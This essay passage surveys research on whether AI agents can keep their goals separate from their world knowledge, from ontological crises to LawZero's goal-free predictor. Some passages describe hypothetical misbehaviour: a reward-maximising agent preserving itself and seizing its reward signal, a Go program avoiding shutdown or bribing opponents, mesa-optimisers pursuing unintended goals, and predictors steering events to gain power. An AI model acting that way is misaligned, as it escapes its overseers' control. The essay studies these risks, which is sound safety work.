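He and colleagues next had MuZero plan with its model. MuZero normally concentrates its search on moves that it already favours. They removed this guidance so that the program considered all moves equally, and had it estimate results by playing out random moves within the model. In the pole game, it did much worse than the same search with a perfect model, and in the spacecraft game and Breakout, it failed completely. With the guidance restored, planning led to better play in the pole and spacecraft games than the moves MuZero would have chosen without planning,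 though the improvement was much smaller than with a perfect model. Planning didn't help in Breakout. MuZero's learned preferences seem to keep its search among the moves whose results its model predicts accurately.

These experiments changed the program's behaviour but kept the same reward. A new goal would be harder to handle, because the model would have to evaluate unfamiliar moves and predict a reward it had never been trained on. MuZero's model would very likely do worse in that case, although He and colleagues didn't test it. They also warn that their results may not apply to programs that learn their models in other ways, such as by reconstructing what they observe.

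MuZero is a good example of very high ability without knowledge that can serve many goals. But each copy of MuZero masters only one game, so it doesn't show that an agent that had to achieve many kinds of goals could manage without such knowledge. MuZero's difficulty with unfamiliar moves makes it seem less likely that one could.

### States that depend on goals

MuZero's designers chose to train it only on what affects its reward. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes that minds in general work in a similar way, and that an agent's descriptions of the world and its evaluations both arise from its goals. In most AI research, by contrast, a designer first describes the possible states of the world and then assigns a reward to each. The paper takes its idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that we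 group different objects together as "cups" because any of them would serve when we want to drink, not because anything in the world makes them cups.

To turn this into a theory, Amir and colleagues define an experience as a sequence of actions and observations. Each policy produces a probability distribution over experiences, and a goal is a ranking of these distributions. Distributions that the agent ranks equally belong to the same *telic state*, from the Greek for "end" or "purpose". Suppose you want to walk to the park and don't care which route you take. All routes then fall into one telic state. If you decide you'd also like coffee on the way, the state splits in two, because only some routes pass your favourite café.

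On this theory, changing an agent's goal also changes how it describes its situation, so the two can't vary independently. People's categories probably do often work this way. Someone crossing a road notices the traffic lights, while someone looking for a taxi notices which taxis are free.

However, the walker can split the routes into two groups only if she already knows which of them pass the café, and her wish for coffee did not give her that knowledge. Amir and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, and they do not address how it learns that model. In their theory, the goal determines how the agent groups its predictions but does not change the predictions. Such an agent could change its goal and regroup its experiences without losing any knowledge.

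The theory would be a real alternative to separable knowledge if agents kept only the groups and forgot the details that didn't matter to their current goals. A walker who did this would have to explore the city again when she wanted coffee. Robinson and Berridge's rats remembered more than their current goals required. While they found salt disgusting, all that mattered to them was that the lever signaled something nasty. If they had remembered only that, they would have kept avoiding the lever once they wanted salt.

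## Do an agent's goals survive a change in its concepts?

When Amir and colleagues' walker changed her goal, her description of the world changed with it. An agent's goal can also change because the agent learns something new. Most learning leaves the goal unchanged. A delivery robot that learns that a bridge has closed takes another route to the same address. But learning can also replace an agent's ontology, the set of concepts in which it describes the world. If the agent's builders stated its goal in the old concepts, it may not be clear what the goal means in the new ones.

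### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent can't plan for its goal until it works out what the goal means in the new model.

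Physicists changed their theory of heat without much trouble, and people still heat their homes to 20 degrees. But somebody had to work out what temperature was in the new theory, and an agent would have to do the same for everything its goals refer to. Capable agents can't easily avoid this problem, because programmers who write a goal by hand have to use concepts they understand, and an agent that could never improve on those concepts would not be very powerful.

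De Blanc's proposed solution is to translate the goal. The agent works out, for each state in the new model, how likely it is to correspond to each state in the old one, and then averages the old utilities:

utility of a new state = Σ P(old state | new state) × U(old state)

To find these probabilities, a program compares how the two models behave. It translates a situation from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, translates that prediction back, and checks it against the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and checks that the models predict the same observations. It then searches for the translation that produces the least total disagreement.

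De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best translation from ten runs of the program was, to a close approximation:

| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model |
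|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end of the longer corridor is therefore worth 1 and every other cell 0, as most people would expect.

This goal is easy to translate because the agent can see the right end. If its goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the same translation would make the fourth cell of the new corridor worth 1 and the middle cell worth about 0.5. But the programmer might have meant "third from the left", which is now the middle cell, or "next to the right end", which is now the fourth. In the old corridor these were the same cell, so we can't tell from the goal as she wrote it which she meant.

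De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for one class of models, in which the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and it takes too much computation for large models.

### A choice the facts leave open

Even full knowledge of the facts may not tell an agent how to translate its goal into new concepts. Suppose an agent manages lakes using a model in which every lake is either good, worth 1, or bad, worth 0. The good lakes it knew had clear water and plenty of fish, and the bad ones had neither. It then learns a better model in which a lake is clear, murky or dead. A murky lake has plenty of fish, but its water is thick with algae.

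The agent could translate "good" mainly by the fish or mainly by the clearness of the water:

| New state | Value if fish matter most | Value if clear water matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Murky | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Dead | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two translations agree about clear lakes and dead lakes, and differ only about murky lakes, for which the old model had no category. Suppose one treatment will certainly make a lake murky, while another has an even chance of making it clear or killing it. The second treatment is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 under both translations. An agent that judges lakes by their fish values a murky lake at 0.6 and chooses the first treatment, while an agent that judges them by their water values it at only 0.2 and chooses the second.

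More measurements would not settle the matter. Even if the agent could count every fish and predict the effects of both treatments perfectly, both translations would still be possible. It could adopt a rule, such as de Blanc's, that picks whichever translation makes the two models agree best. But somebody who wanted good lakes because she liked fishing would have no reason to accept the result if the rule favoured clear water. Choosing a rule for translating a goal therefore partly involves choosing what to want.

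We could say that the agent's goal has changed, or that it was always vague and has now become definite. Either way, the old goal and the new facts together do not determine what the agent does next.

### The pointers problem

An agent that serves someone else has a similar difficulty, because it has to connect that person's concepts with its own. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth points out that people infer most of what they value, such as trees, cars and the happiness of others, from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. The problem is to find what in the real world, if anything, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model of it.

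He imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks worlds low if she notices mass graves in them, and the AI concludes that she wants massacres kept out of the news. The AI should aim at what is really happening, not at her impression of it. But some human concepts may not correspond to anything real. If she wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the AI should do for her. If it uses her model of the world, it could make bad predictions, but in a better model her wishes may not be defined.

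Some concepts are less fragile than "ghost". Wentworth thinks that even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise the pattern we call a tree, because examining one tree tells you a good deal about others. This suggests that concepts that help with prediction are the most likely to survive, and that many human goals would survive with them. Even a useful concept can have unclear boundaries, as "good lake" did.

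In a comment on *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher Abram Demski argues that how to translate a person's goals into new concepts depends on that person's preferences, so nobody should impose a method from outside. Suppose a woman puts out food for her grandmother's ghost and then stops believing in ghosts. She might give up the habit, or keep it as a way of remembering her grandmother. Demski would want an AI to learn how people think they ought to deal with such discoveries, which is not always how they do. If he is right, a person's other preferences may leave less freedom in translating a goal than the lake example suggests. An artificial agent would have such preferences to guide it only if its builders or its training had supplied them.

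### Does new understanding bring new values?

The AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suspects that translation is only part of the problem. A mind must understand a great deal to have large effects on the world, and gaining that understanding changes the mind. He gives several reasons to expect the mind's values to change too.

Suppose an agent acquires a part that understands chemistry. Its other parts use the chemistry part's predictions and recommendations, but they don't understand chemistry themselves, so they can't be sure the advice is neutral. They could check some of it by working out the answers again, but this would take a lot of computation and might not catch everything.

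To use new understanding, a mind also has to connect it with its other abilities and extend it to new situations. A simulation of a coffee cup does not, by itself, enable a machine to pick up a cup or talk about one. If understanding arrives faster than the mind can do this, Benson-Tilsen argues, the understanding must come with some agency of its own. New understanding can also serve goals other than the one that led to it, as when curious scientists' research into radiation made nuclear weapons possible. New concepts change which possible worlds the mind can think about, so it has to decide how to value worlds it could not previously describe.

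Benson-Tilsen concludes that a mind's values shift when it fully integrates a new body of understanding, and that a mind that keeps the understanding separate contains a second agent whose aims may conflict with its own. A mind that learns a great deal must therefore accept either a lot of change in its values or a lot of internal conflict.

This conclusion depends on a very broad definition of values, which includes almost any way that part of a mind controls the rest of the mind or the world. By that definition, the chemistry part brings new values even if its advice is honest and accurate. But an agent can take honest advice about chemistry and keep steering towards the same outcomes, just as the delivery robot fully integrates the news about the bridge without drift or conflict. The dilemma is more convincing when the new understanding brings new concepts or comes from something that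 has aims of its own.

Benson-Tilsen is himself unsure that a mind's values have to change when it integrates new understanding. He asks why the mind could not keep pursuing its old goals, and act on its new understanding only when it can describe the consequences unambiguously in its old concepts.

In a later essay, *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) asks whether a mind could keep its values in one part at all. He suggests that a human value is spread through many parts of the mind. Caring about a friend includes noticing her in the street, remembering what you have done together, and having skills you habitually use with her. He thinks that if someone lost all of this and kept only a feeling of warmth, the warmth might soon fade. He answers "Maybe!" to the question of whether a more cleanly designed mind could keep its values separate.

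He then gives a reason why even such a mind might not fully succeed. To like blueberries, a person has to know what they are, which she learns by seeing and handling them. Her liking them therefore depends on her eyes and hands, or on something else that connects her with the fruit. This shows that the value needs knowledge to have any content, but not that the two are stored together. Someone with an allergy uses the same eyesight to avoid blueberries, so the ability to recognise them can serve opposite goals.

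Benson-Tilsen also describes a kind of value that might survive large changes in an agent's concepts. People who value parliamentary government want a parliament to decide new questions, including ones nobody can yet imagine. They don't need to rank every possible law in advance, because they can apply the same procedure to new subjects. An agent could similarly aim to follow a certain procedure whenever its concepts changed. He does not think such a value runs through the whole mind as friendship does. He compares it to a table, which touches everything resting on it but is still a separate object.

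However, an agent using the procedure has to be able to understand what is new. A parliament that could not understand a powerful technology, for example, would lose control to people who could. A procedure also doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep its original aims, since a parliament can vote for things that would have horrified its founders.

### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher, questions the view that goals and intelligence lie on axes at right angles. She also rejects the opposite view, which she calls diagonality, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Her *obliqueness thesis* is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents want the same things. She adds that agents contain some components that change as they think more but don't converge, so agents tend not to divide into beliefs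 that converge and values that stay fixed.

Taylor argues from bounded rationality that agents' values should change as they become more intelligent. No real agent can do all the calculations that ideal decision theory requires, so agents of low intelligence tend to have inconsistent preferences. For example, someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. A trader could keep charging her a penny for each swap forever. More intelligent agents should tend to remove such inconsistencies from their preferences.

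This is a good reason to expect some change, but it is little help in predicting the direction. The drinker can escape the trader by reversing any one of her three preferences, since each reversal would make them consistent. Consistency also doesn't depend on where she stores her preferences. A machine could keep its preferences in a separate file and correct the file whenever it found that they formed a circle.

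Her next argument uses *logical induction*, a method of giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. A growing number of programs bet on the statements in a market, whose prices serve as the probabilities, and a theorem prover settles bets when it can. Different markets may end up with different probabilities for statements that can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms, but within each market these probabilities change as trading makes them consistent with the probabilities of other statements. If a designer adds symbols for the utility of outcomes, the probabilities of statements about utility will change in the same way.

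In that design, utilities drift because the designer lets the market set them. She could instead write a fixed rule and use the market only to estimate what the rule implies. Suppose an agent gets one point for every prime number it prints. It may change its mind about whether a certain large number is prime, and so about whether to print it, but the rule stays the same.

Taylor could answer that few goals are as precise as this one. An agent that wants good lakes has to interpret its rule, and its interpretation may change as it thinks. But then the argument from logical induction is not enough without her argument about changes of ontology, which I find the strongest of the three.

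Utility functions are naturally written in terms of some ontology, and more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies, so an agent's intelligence affects its utility function through its concepts. If a new ontology only adds detail to the old one, translating between them is easy, just as adding furniture to a floor plan leaves the rooms where they were. But if the new ontology has a different structure, like a house with more rooms and different connections between them, the old one can be made to fit only by distorting it. Taylor thinks the great changes in physics were of this second kind. One could measure the distortion and choose the translation with the least, but she objects that choosing a measure looks more like a preference than a requirement of reason. The murky lake example supports her objection.

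Taylor knows of no satisfactory solution, and says she would change her mind about this argument if someone found one. How much the problem matters depends on how often new concepts disturb the things an agent cares about. The end of the corridor and the concept of a tree both survived the change well. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are only 3 degrees apart, which would make them almost diagonal, while one of her readers suggested 60 degrees. She admits that it is unclear what this number measures.

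Taylor also argues from the duality of beliefs and values, which applies equally to the airport planner, and from the danger that unplanned optimisers will arise inside a system.

### Agents that reconsider their goals

So far, the agent has tried to keep its goal but has had trouble interpreting it. Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent agent might decide to give up its goal. The usual argument against this is that a rational agent judges every action by its present final goal, and abandoning that goal is nearly always a bad way to achieve it. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) calls this the finality argument and objects that it assumes an agent's final goal is entirely separate from its understanding of the world.

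Totschnig accepts that today's machines seem to support the assumption, because a programmer could give a self-driving car the goal of knocking down stop signs instead of driving safely. But he argues that for an agent with a general understanding of the world, what a goal means and whether the agent considers it worth pursuing both depend on that understanding.

He illustrates the point about meaning with a question from the philosopher Steve Petersen about Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns everything into paper clips. Once the AI has used up all the paper and all the people who could use a paper clip, do the objects it makes still count as paper clips? The AI has to decide, and its answer may depend on what it has learned about the purpose of paper clips.

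In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) replies that she too finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence with a rigid idea of a paper clip, but that this does not prove such a thing is impossible. A programmer could define a paper clip by its shape and material and leave out its purpose.

Dennis reads Totschnig as saying that goals get their force from higher-level values, which an agent may acquire for itself as it becomes more intelligent. Dennis points out that a fixed utility function could produce much the same behaviour. An agent whose fixed aim was to serve humanity might make paper clips until there were enough, and then choose another product. It would appear to have reconsidered its goal, but it would have changed only an intermediate one.

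Dennis still rejects the finality argument, for a different reason. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so an agent might do something without foreseeing that it would change its utility function. She also expects that real agents will often not simply maximise expected utility, since they have limited time and may want to avoid risk. Such agents might sometimes change their utility functions deliberately. These changes would result from imperfect reasoning and prediction, so they don't require the agent's goals and knowledge to be inseparable.

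Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, approach the question by distinguishing two meanings of "intelligence". Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. General intelligence, as people have it, includes the ability to step back from a task and consider it in a wider context. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may remember that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win.

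Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved Go program. People who fear such a program expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think this far beyond the board would not also conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. They argue that the orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, but would need substantial new arguments to be credible for general intelligence.

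Müller and Cannon consider two ways to resist this conclusion. One is to claim that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to discover by reflecting. The other is to claim that an agent could see that its goal was wrong and still have no motivation to change it, as Hume's view allows. They think anyone who relies on either claim has to defend it.

But an agent can understand a thought without being moved by it. A Go program could learn that people consider some things more important than Go, and use this to predict when its opponents will stop playing. The thought that it will lose if someone turns it off affects its plans because its goal is already to win. The thought that other things matter more would change its plans only if something in the program responded to that thought. The chess player responds to it because she cares about the child's enjoyment.

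Humans sometimes revise goals that seem final. This shows that a generally intelligent agent can have revisable goals, not that every such agent must. On The Ethics Blog (2022), the philosopher Pär Segerdahl suspects that Totschnig, too, is projecting a human self-image onto future AI when he imagines an AI that critically reconsiders its final goals.

### Ways to keep an old goal

A designer could avoid ontological crises by defining the goal over the agent's sensory signals. The agent can still recognize a reward signal of 5 after it revises its theory of atoms. AIXI, the ideal agent from the discussion of orthogonality, works this way. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because builders care about what the agent does to the world, and the signal is only a proxy for that. The agent might learn to manipulate the signal. The solution also requires the agent to keep the same sensors.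 If an engineer replaces its camera with sonar, a goal defined over the camera's signals has to be translated.

Another possibility is Benson-Tilsen's suggestion that the agent act only on consequences it can describe clearly in its old concepts. The lake agent could describe a clear lake as good and a dead one as bad, but it could not describe a murky one as either. If it avoided whatever it could not describe, this caution would lead it to reject the treatment that made the lake murky and take the gamble, which kills the lake half the time. The agent could instead do nothing, or ask someone what she meant by a good lake, but the more its concepts changed, the more often it would have to stop.

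The agent might also keep the old objects in its model and treat the new theory as a more detailed account of how they behave, so its goal never has to refer to the new theory's objects. People did something like this when they learned that tables were made of atoms and continued to want tables. This works as long as the old objects have a place in the new theory, so it would not work for a goal about ghosts.

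If none of these methods works perfectly, a weaker form of orthogonality can still be true. *General purpose intelligence* claims only that highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal can exist, which does not require a goal to keep its meaning as an agent learns. Builders could in principle give the finished agent a goal in its final ontology. This would rule out some goals, such as making ghosts happy, because no accurate ontology contains ghosts. But an agent that understands lakes perfectly could still want them murky, clear or dead.

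### Dependence is not fusion

As with junction 4117, a goal can depend on an agent's concepts even if the agent stores the two separately. Suppose the lake agent keeps its utilities for "good" and "bad" in a separate file. When it replaces its model of lakes, the file does not change, but the two labels no longer match anything the agent predicts.

An engineer can then change the agent's goal without changing what it knows about fish or algae, for example by raising the value of murky lakes from 0.2 to 0.6 in the new file. But she can't replace the agent's ontology and leave its goal alone, because the goal has to be reinterpreted in terms of the new concepts. If she doesn't decide what it now means, the agent's own method of translation will determine that.

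## What do designers gain and lose by keeping goals and knowledge apart?

The lake agent keeps its utilities in a separate file. Since about 1970, AI researchers have designed many agents that similarly store the goal in one place and what the agent knows in another, because this makes a system easier to reuse and correct. But the separation is rarely complete, and it has drawbacks.

### Planners and belief-desire-intention agents

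A classical planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Since 1998, many researchers have written its input in a shared format, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which uses two files. The domain file describes what actions do. For a warehouse robot, it might state that the robot can load a parcel when both are in the same place, and that loading puts the parcel on the robot. The problem file lists the particular parcels and places, where everything is at the start, and the goal, such as having parcel 7 at dock 2.

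A user can send the parcel to dock 5 instead by changing one line and running the planner again. The planner must search for a new plan from the beginning, but its description of loading and driving stays the same. If the robot goes to the wrong dock, an engineer can read the files and see whether the goal or the description of the warehouse was wrong.

However, the domain file limits the goals that a user can state, even though it contains no goal itself. Whoever writes the file has to decide which facts to include, usually with certain goals in mind. If the file never mentions temperature, nobody can give the planner the goal of keeping the milk cold.

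Belief-desire-intention agents add a third store to those for beliefs and goals. It holds intentions, which are the plans the agent has committed itself to. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a belief and a desire together, because it commits a person to a plan. Computer scientists such as Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this idea into a software design. To save time, the agent usually takes its plans from a library that programmers have written in advance. Each plan's label gives the goal it serves and the circumstances in which it works.

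A user can add or delete a goal in one step, but the agent can pursue a new goal only if the library contains a plan for it. The plans also have facts built into them. If the post room moves from the third floor to the fourth, updating the agent's belief about where it is won't change a plan that includes taking the lift to the third floor.

Deleting a goal may not stop an agent from pursuing it. Rao and Georgeff described several levels of commitment that an agent can have to its intentions. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, so it would go on delivering a parcel after its user had deleted the goal. An open-minded agent drops the intention once it no longer has the goal.

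### Goals as rewards and costs

A planner's user has to be able to write the goal down. In AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal agent, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter avoided this by having the goal arrive from outside as a stream of rewards. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far. It then follows the policy with the highest score:

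score of a policy = Σ 2^(−length of program in bits) × total reward the program predicts for that policy

Shorter programs get more weight, so a program that is ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times as much. No real computer could do the calculation.

AIXI's formula fixes the instruction to maximise reward, but AIXI has to learn what earns reward, just as it has to learn how objects fall. Suppose its operator stops rewarding it for tidying a room and starts rewarding it for cooking. The formula doesn't change, and AIXI keeps tidying until its observations show that tidying no longer earns reward. It then changes its predictions and starts to cook. Its apparent goal of a tidy room was one of its beliefs about where rewards come from.

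So the operator can redirect AIXI only by changing what it believes, and AIXI may come to believe something the operator didn't intend. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that an agent's best strategy for maximising reward, if it can manage it, is to preserve itself and take control of the reward signal.

In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design that puts the goal inside the agent but outside its world model. The agent uses the world model to predict the results of possible actions and a cost module to score those results, then chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Part of the cost module is hard-wired, so training can't alter it. This part might assign a cost to damage or a low battery. Another part, the critic, learns to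 predict hard-wired costs that lie too far ahead for the agent to simulate in detail.

A designer could replace the hard-wired costs and keep the world model, but the critic would have to learn again.

### What a value function stores

LeCun's critic is a learned value function, like MuZero's, and combines facts and goals in a single number. Suppose a robot earns 5 points whenever it brings a parcel to the post room. On its usual route from the entrance, it visits the post room twice before its battery runs down, so the entrance has a value of 10. That value depends on the layout of the building, the battery, the route and the points. If an engineer rewards the robot for bringing coffee to the kitchen instead, she can't work out the entrance's new value from the old one.

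In 1993 the neuroscientist Peter Dayan described a way to keep some of these facts separate. In his *successor representation*, the agent stores how often it expects to visit each place, and multiplies by the rewards afterwards:

value of a place = Σ expected visits to each place from there × reward at that place

If the robot expects two visits to the post room and one to the kitchen, the entrance is worth 2 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 10. If the engineer then gives 4 points for each kitchen visit and none for the post room, the robot can immediately calculate the new value, 2 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4.

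But the stored visits describe a route the robot learned for delivering parcels. The best route for delivering coffee might pass the kitchen three times, which would make the entrance worth 12. The robot can't discover this from its table of visits, because the old goal determined which facts the robot collected.

### World models that receive their goals later

Meta researchers, including LeCun, have built a robot controller that plans with a world model and has no critic (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025, *V-JEPA 2*). They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and had the network predict its own encoder's numerical description of the missing parts, rather than every pixel. They then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot-arm footage to predict how the arm's movements would change the scene. The footage had no labels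 showing what the arm's task was or whether it had succeeded.

A user gives the system a goal by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The system encodes the photograph, imagines many possible movements, and looks for the plan with the lowest cost:

cost of a plan = distance between the predicted encoding of the scene and the encoding of the photograph

The arm makes the first movement, and then the system plans again. The user can change the goal by supplying another photograph, without changing either network.

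Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training footage. They compared it with Octo, a controller that had learned to imitate recorded movements. The success rates were:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere | 15% | 80% |
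| Pick up a box and put it somewhere | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for a system that had never received a reward, but each movement took 16 seconds to plan. The system also couldn't plan far ahead, so for the tasks in the last two rows, the researchers had to supply three photographs in turn, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. A critic could have learned that grasping a cup is progress towards moving it, but only if the designers had trained it for such goals. Assran and colleagues suggest that a separate policy, trained inside the world model, could make planning faster.

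The photograph's meaning also depends on the encoder, which leaves out details that are hard to predict, such as the exact position of each blade of grass. If the encoder leaves out a detail, the robot can't aim for it, even if the photograph shows it clearly. A retrained encoder would turn the same photograph into different numbers. This resembles the problem with junction 4117, except that the user still has the photograph and can encode it again.

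Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, includes a value function and can attempt much longer tasks. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it to play the video game Minecraft in three stages. It first learned to predict what would happen in 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with no task specified. Next, it received one of 20 tasks as an extra input and learned to predict the players' actions and the rewards for completing the task. Finally, it practised inside its own world model, while the researchers changed only the parts that choose actions and estimate values. Dreamer 4 never played the real game during training.

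Hafner and colleagues then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 one-hour games. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of the games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Getting a diamond takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An agent the researchers built from Gemma 3, a general model of images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of its games. Even before Dreamer 4 practised, its world model was a better basis for imitating the players than Gemma 3, which had learned from far more data. So knowledge the system acquired before it had any task was useful for many tasks.

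Dreamer 4's goal is specified in several places. Designers can switch among the 20 tasks by changing only an input. In the diamond test, a fixed script outside the network supplied one task after another. This script probably did much of the long-term planning, because the value function discounts rewards by 0.3% per step. At 20 steps a second, a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its full value. For a new task, designers could start from the same world model, but they would need to label recordings with new rewards and retrain the parts that predict rewards, choose actions and estimate values.

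### Preventing wishful belief

Dreamer 4 uses one large network both to model the world and to choose actions, so its goals and knowledge are not stored entirely separately. Hafner and colleagues instead control which way information flows. The part that chooses actions can use everything in the world model, but the world model has no access to the task. The task can therefore affect the world model's predictions only through the actions Dreamer 4 takes.

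Without this restriction, the world model might learn that recordings labelled "get a diamond" often end with a diamond. It could then predict a diamond whenever it received that task, whatever the agent did, so the agent would have no incentive to dig.

The choice of training data can have a similar effect. Half of Dreamer 4's recordings at the second stage showed players completing one of the tasks, and the other half were a random sample. Hafner and colleagues trained the world model's predictions only on the random half, to avoid what they call "optimistic generations". Suppose players who try to jump a pit of lava survive one time in ten. If the world model had learned equally from random attempts and successful ones, it would have seen players survive 55% of the time, and Dreamer 4 would have practised in a simulated world where lava was much less dangerous than in the actual game.

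People may have the same problem. *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), an article by the AI company Conjecture, argues that our values and beliefs are entangled, so that changing one can change the other. In its example, someone has an idea for a tool, and a colleague raises practical objections. The objections are evidence about whether the tool will work, but the inventor resists them because he is fond of his own idea. The article says people can separate their values from their beliefs, but only with effort and for one matter at a time. It supports its argument with familiar examples and reports no experiment. Another explanation is that people have separate beliefs and desires, and that their desires influence how they collect and judge evidence.

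Wishful belief is a serious cost of fusing goals with knowledge, because a mistake made for one purpose affects every other use of the same belief. Suppose a hospital wants a screening program to be cautious, and trains it to count each ill patient twice. Bengio and colleagues consider a program with this kind of weighting to have a preference. If a patient has a 20% chance of being ill, the program reports:

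(2 × 0.2) ÷ (2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 33%

Suppose a doctor examines every patient whose weighted probability of illness is above 50%. She could choose the same patients by using unweighted probabilities and lowering the threshold to 33%. Both methods are equally cautious, but only the second gives the hospital true probabilities for deciding how much medicine to order.

### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI that has knowledge but no goals. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him saying that "pure knowledge machines" are theoretically possible. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop such a system, which he calls Scientist AI. LawZero has a design principle that understanding "can be disentangled from preference over how the world unfolds".

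Scientist AI would answer a question by estimating the probability that a statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to stop it from acquiring goals. One is to change the training data, because a model that learns to continue human writing may learn to imitate human drives, such as the wish to survive. The designers would turn most texts into records of who said what. "This medicine is safe" might become "The manufacturer claimed in March that this medicine is safe", and the predictor would still have to work out whether the medicine is safe. A threat or a plea would become evidence about the person who wrote it.

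The other is to make the training *consequence-invariant*, which means that what happens after people use a prediction never affects how the predictor learns. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with today's assistants, which are trained to please their users and so learn to "care" about the effects of their answers.

If the system needs a goal, designers would put it in a scaffold, an ordinary program that decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. Changing the goal would mean changing the scaffold while leaving the predictor alone. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold would ask the predictor how likely a certain harm is if the system answers and if it does not. It would withhold the answer if the difference in log-odds exceeded a threshold. If answering raised the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, for example, the difference would be:

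ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98) − ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99) = 0.70

With a threshold of 0.5, the system would stay silent.

Even a predictor with no preferences can affect the world, because people act on its answers. Suppose a bank's customers will withdraw their money and cause it to fail if the predictor forecasts its failure, but the bank will survive if the predictor forecasts that it is safe. Both forecasts would come true, so the predictor can't choose between them based on accuracy. One suggestion in the 2025 proposal is to ask the predictor what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. This removes the choice, but the answer may be wrong once people read it.

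Designers also have to decide which subjects to concentrate training on, since no computer can learn everything equally well. They will choose according to what they care about, as the author of a planner's domain file does. Their choice affects what the predictor knows best, but it doesn't have to make the predictor prefer one answer to another.

Scientist AI is still mostly a plan. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for rewriting the training data but gives no finished method. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until researchers train such a predictor on a large scale, nobody can say whether it would be as capable as systems that learn by pursuing goals.

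### Goals that training creates

Designers can label one part of a system "world model" and another "goal", but training determines what those parts do. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that training searches for a network that scores well, and that a network can score well by running a search of its own. Such a network, which they called a mesa-optimiser, might have a different goal from the one its designers used in training.

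Suppose designers train an agent to find the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things would score equally well. If the designers then put the agent in a maze with a blue door and a red chair, it might navigate skillfully to the chair. The designers' program would still reward reaching the door, so anyone who read it to learn the agent's goal would be wrong.

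Hubinger and colleagues also considered two ways an inner optimiser could come to serve the designers' goal. The goal could become part of the optimiser's own objective, or the optimiser could learn the goal as a fact about the world and have the objective of pursuing whatever that knowledge described. An optimiser of the second kind would change what it pursued whenever it learned more about what the designers wanted, much as AIXI does when it learns more about its rewards.

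Jessica Taylor uses the possibility of inner optimisers, which she calls *optimization daemons*, to argue for her obliqueness thesis. She recalls several designs that seemed to keep beliefs and values apart until someone saw how they could fail. A system that only answers questions might influence events so that its predictions come true. A system that makes predictions by searching through a huge number of programs might find one that is an agent, and that program could use its predictions to gain power. Taylor concludes that if a realistic division between beliefs and values exists, it will look very different from the obvious one.

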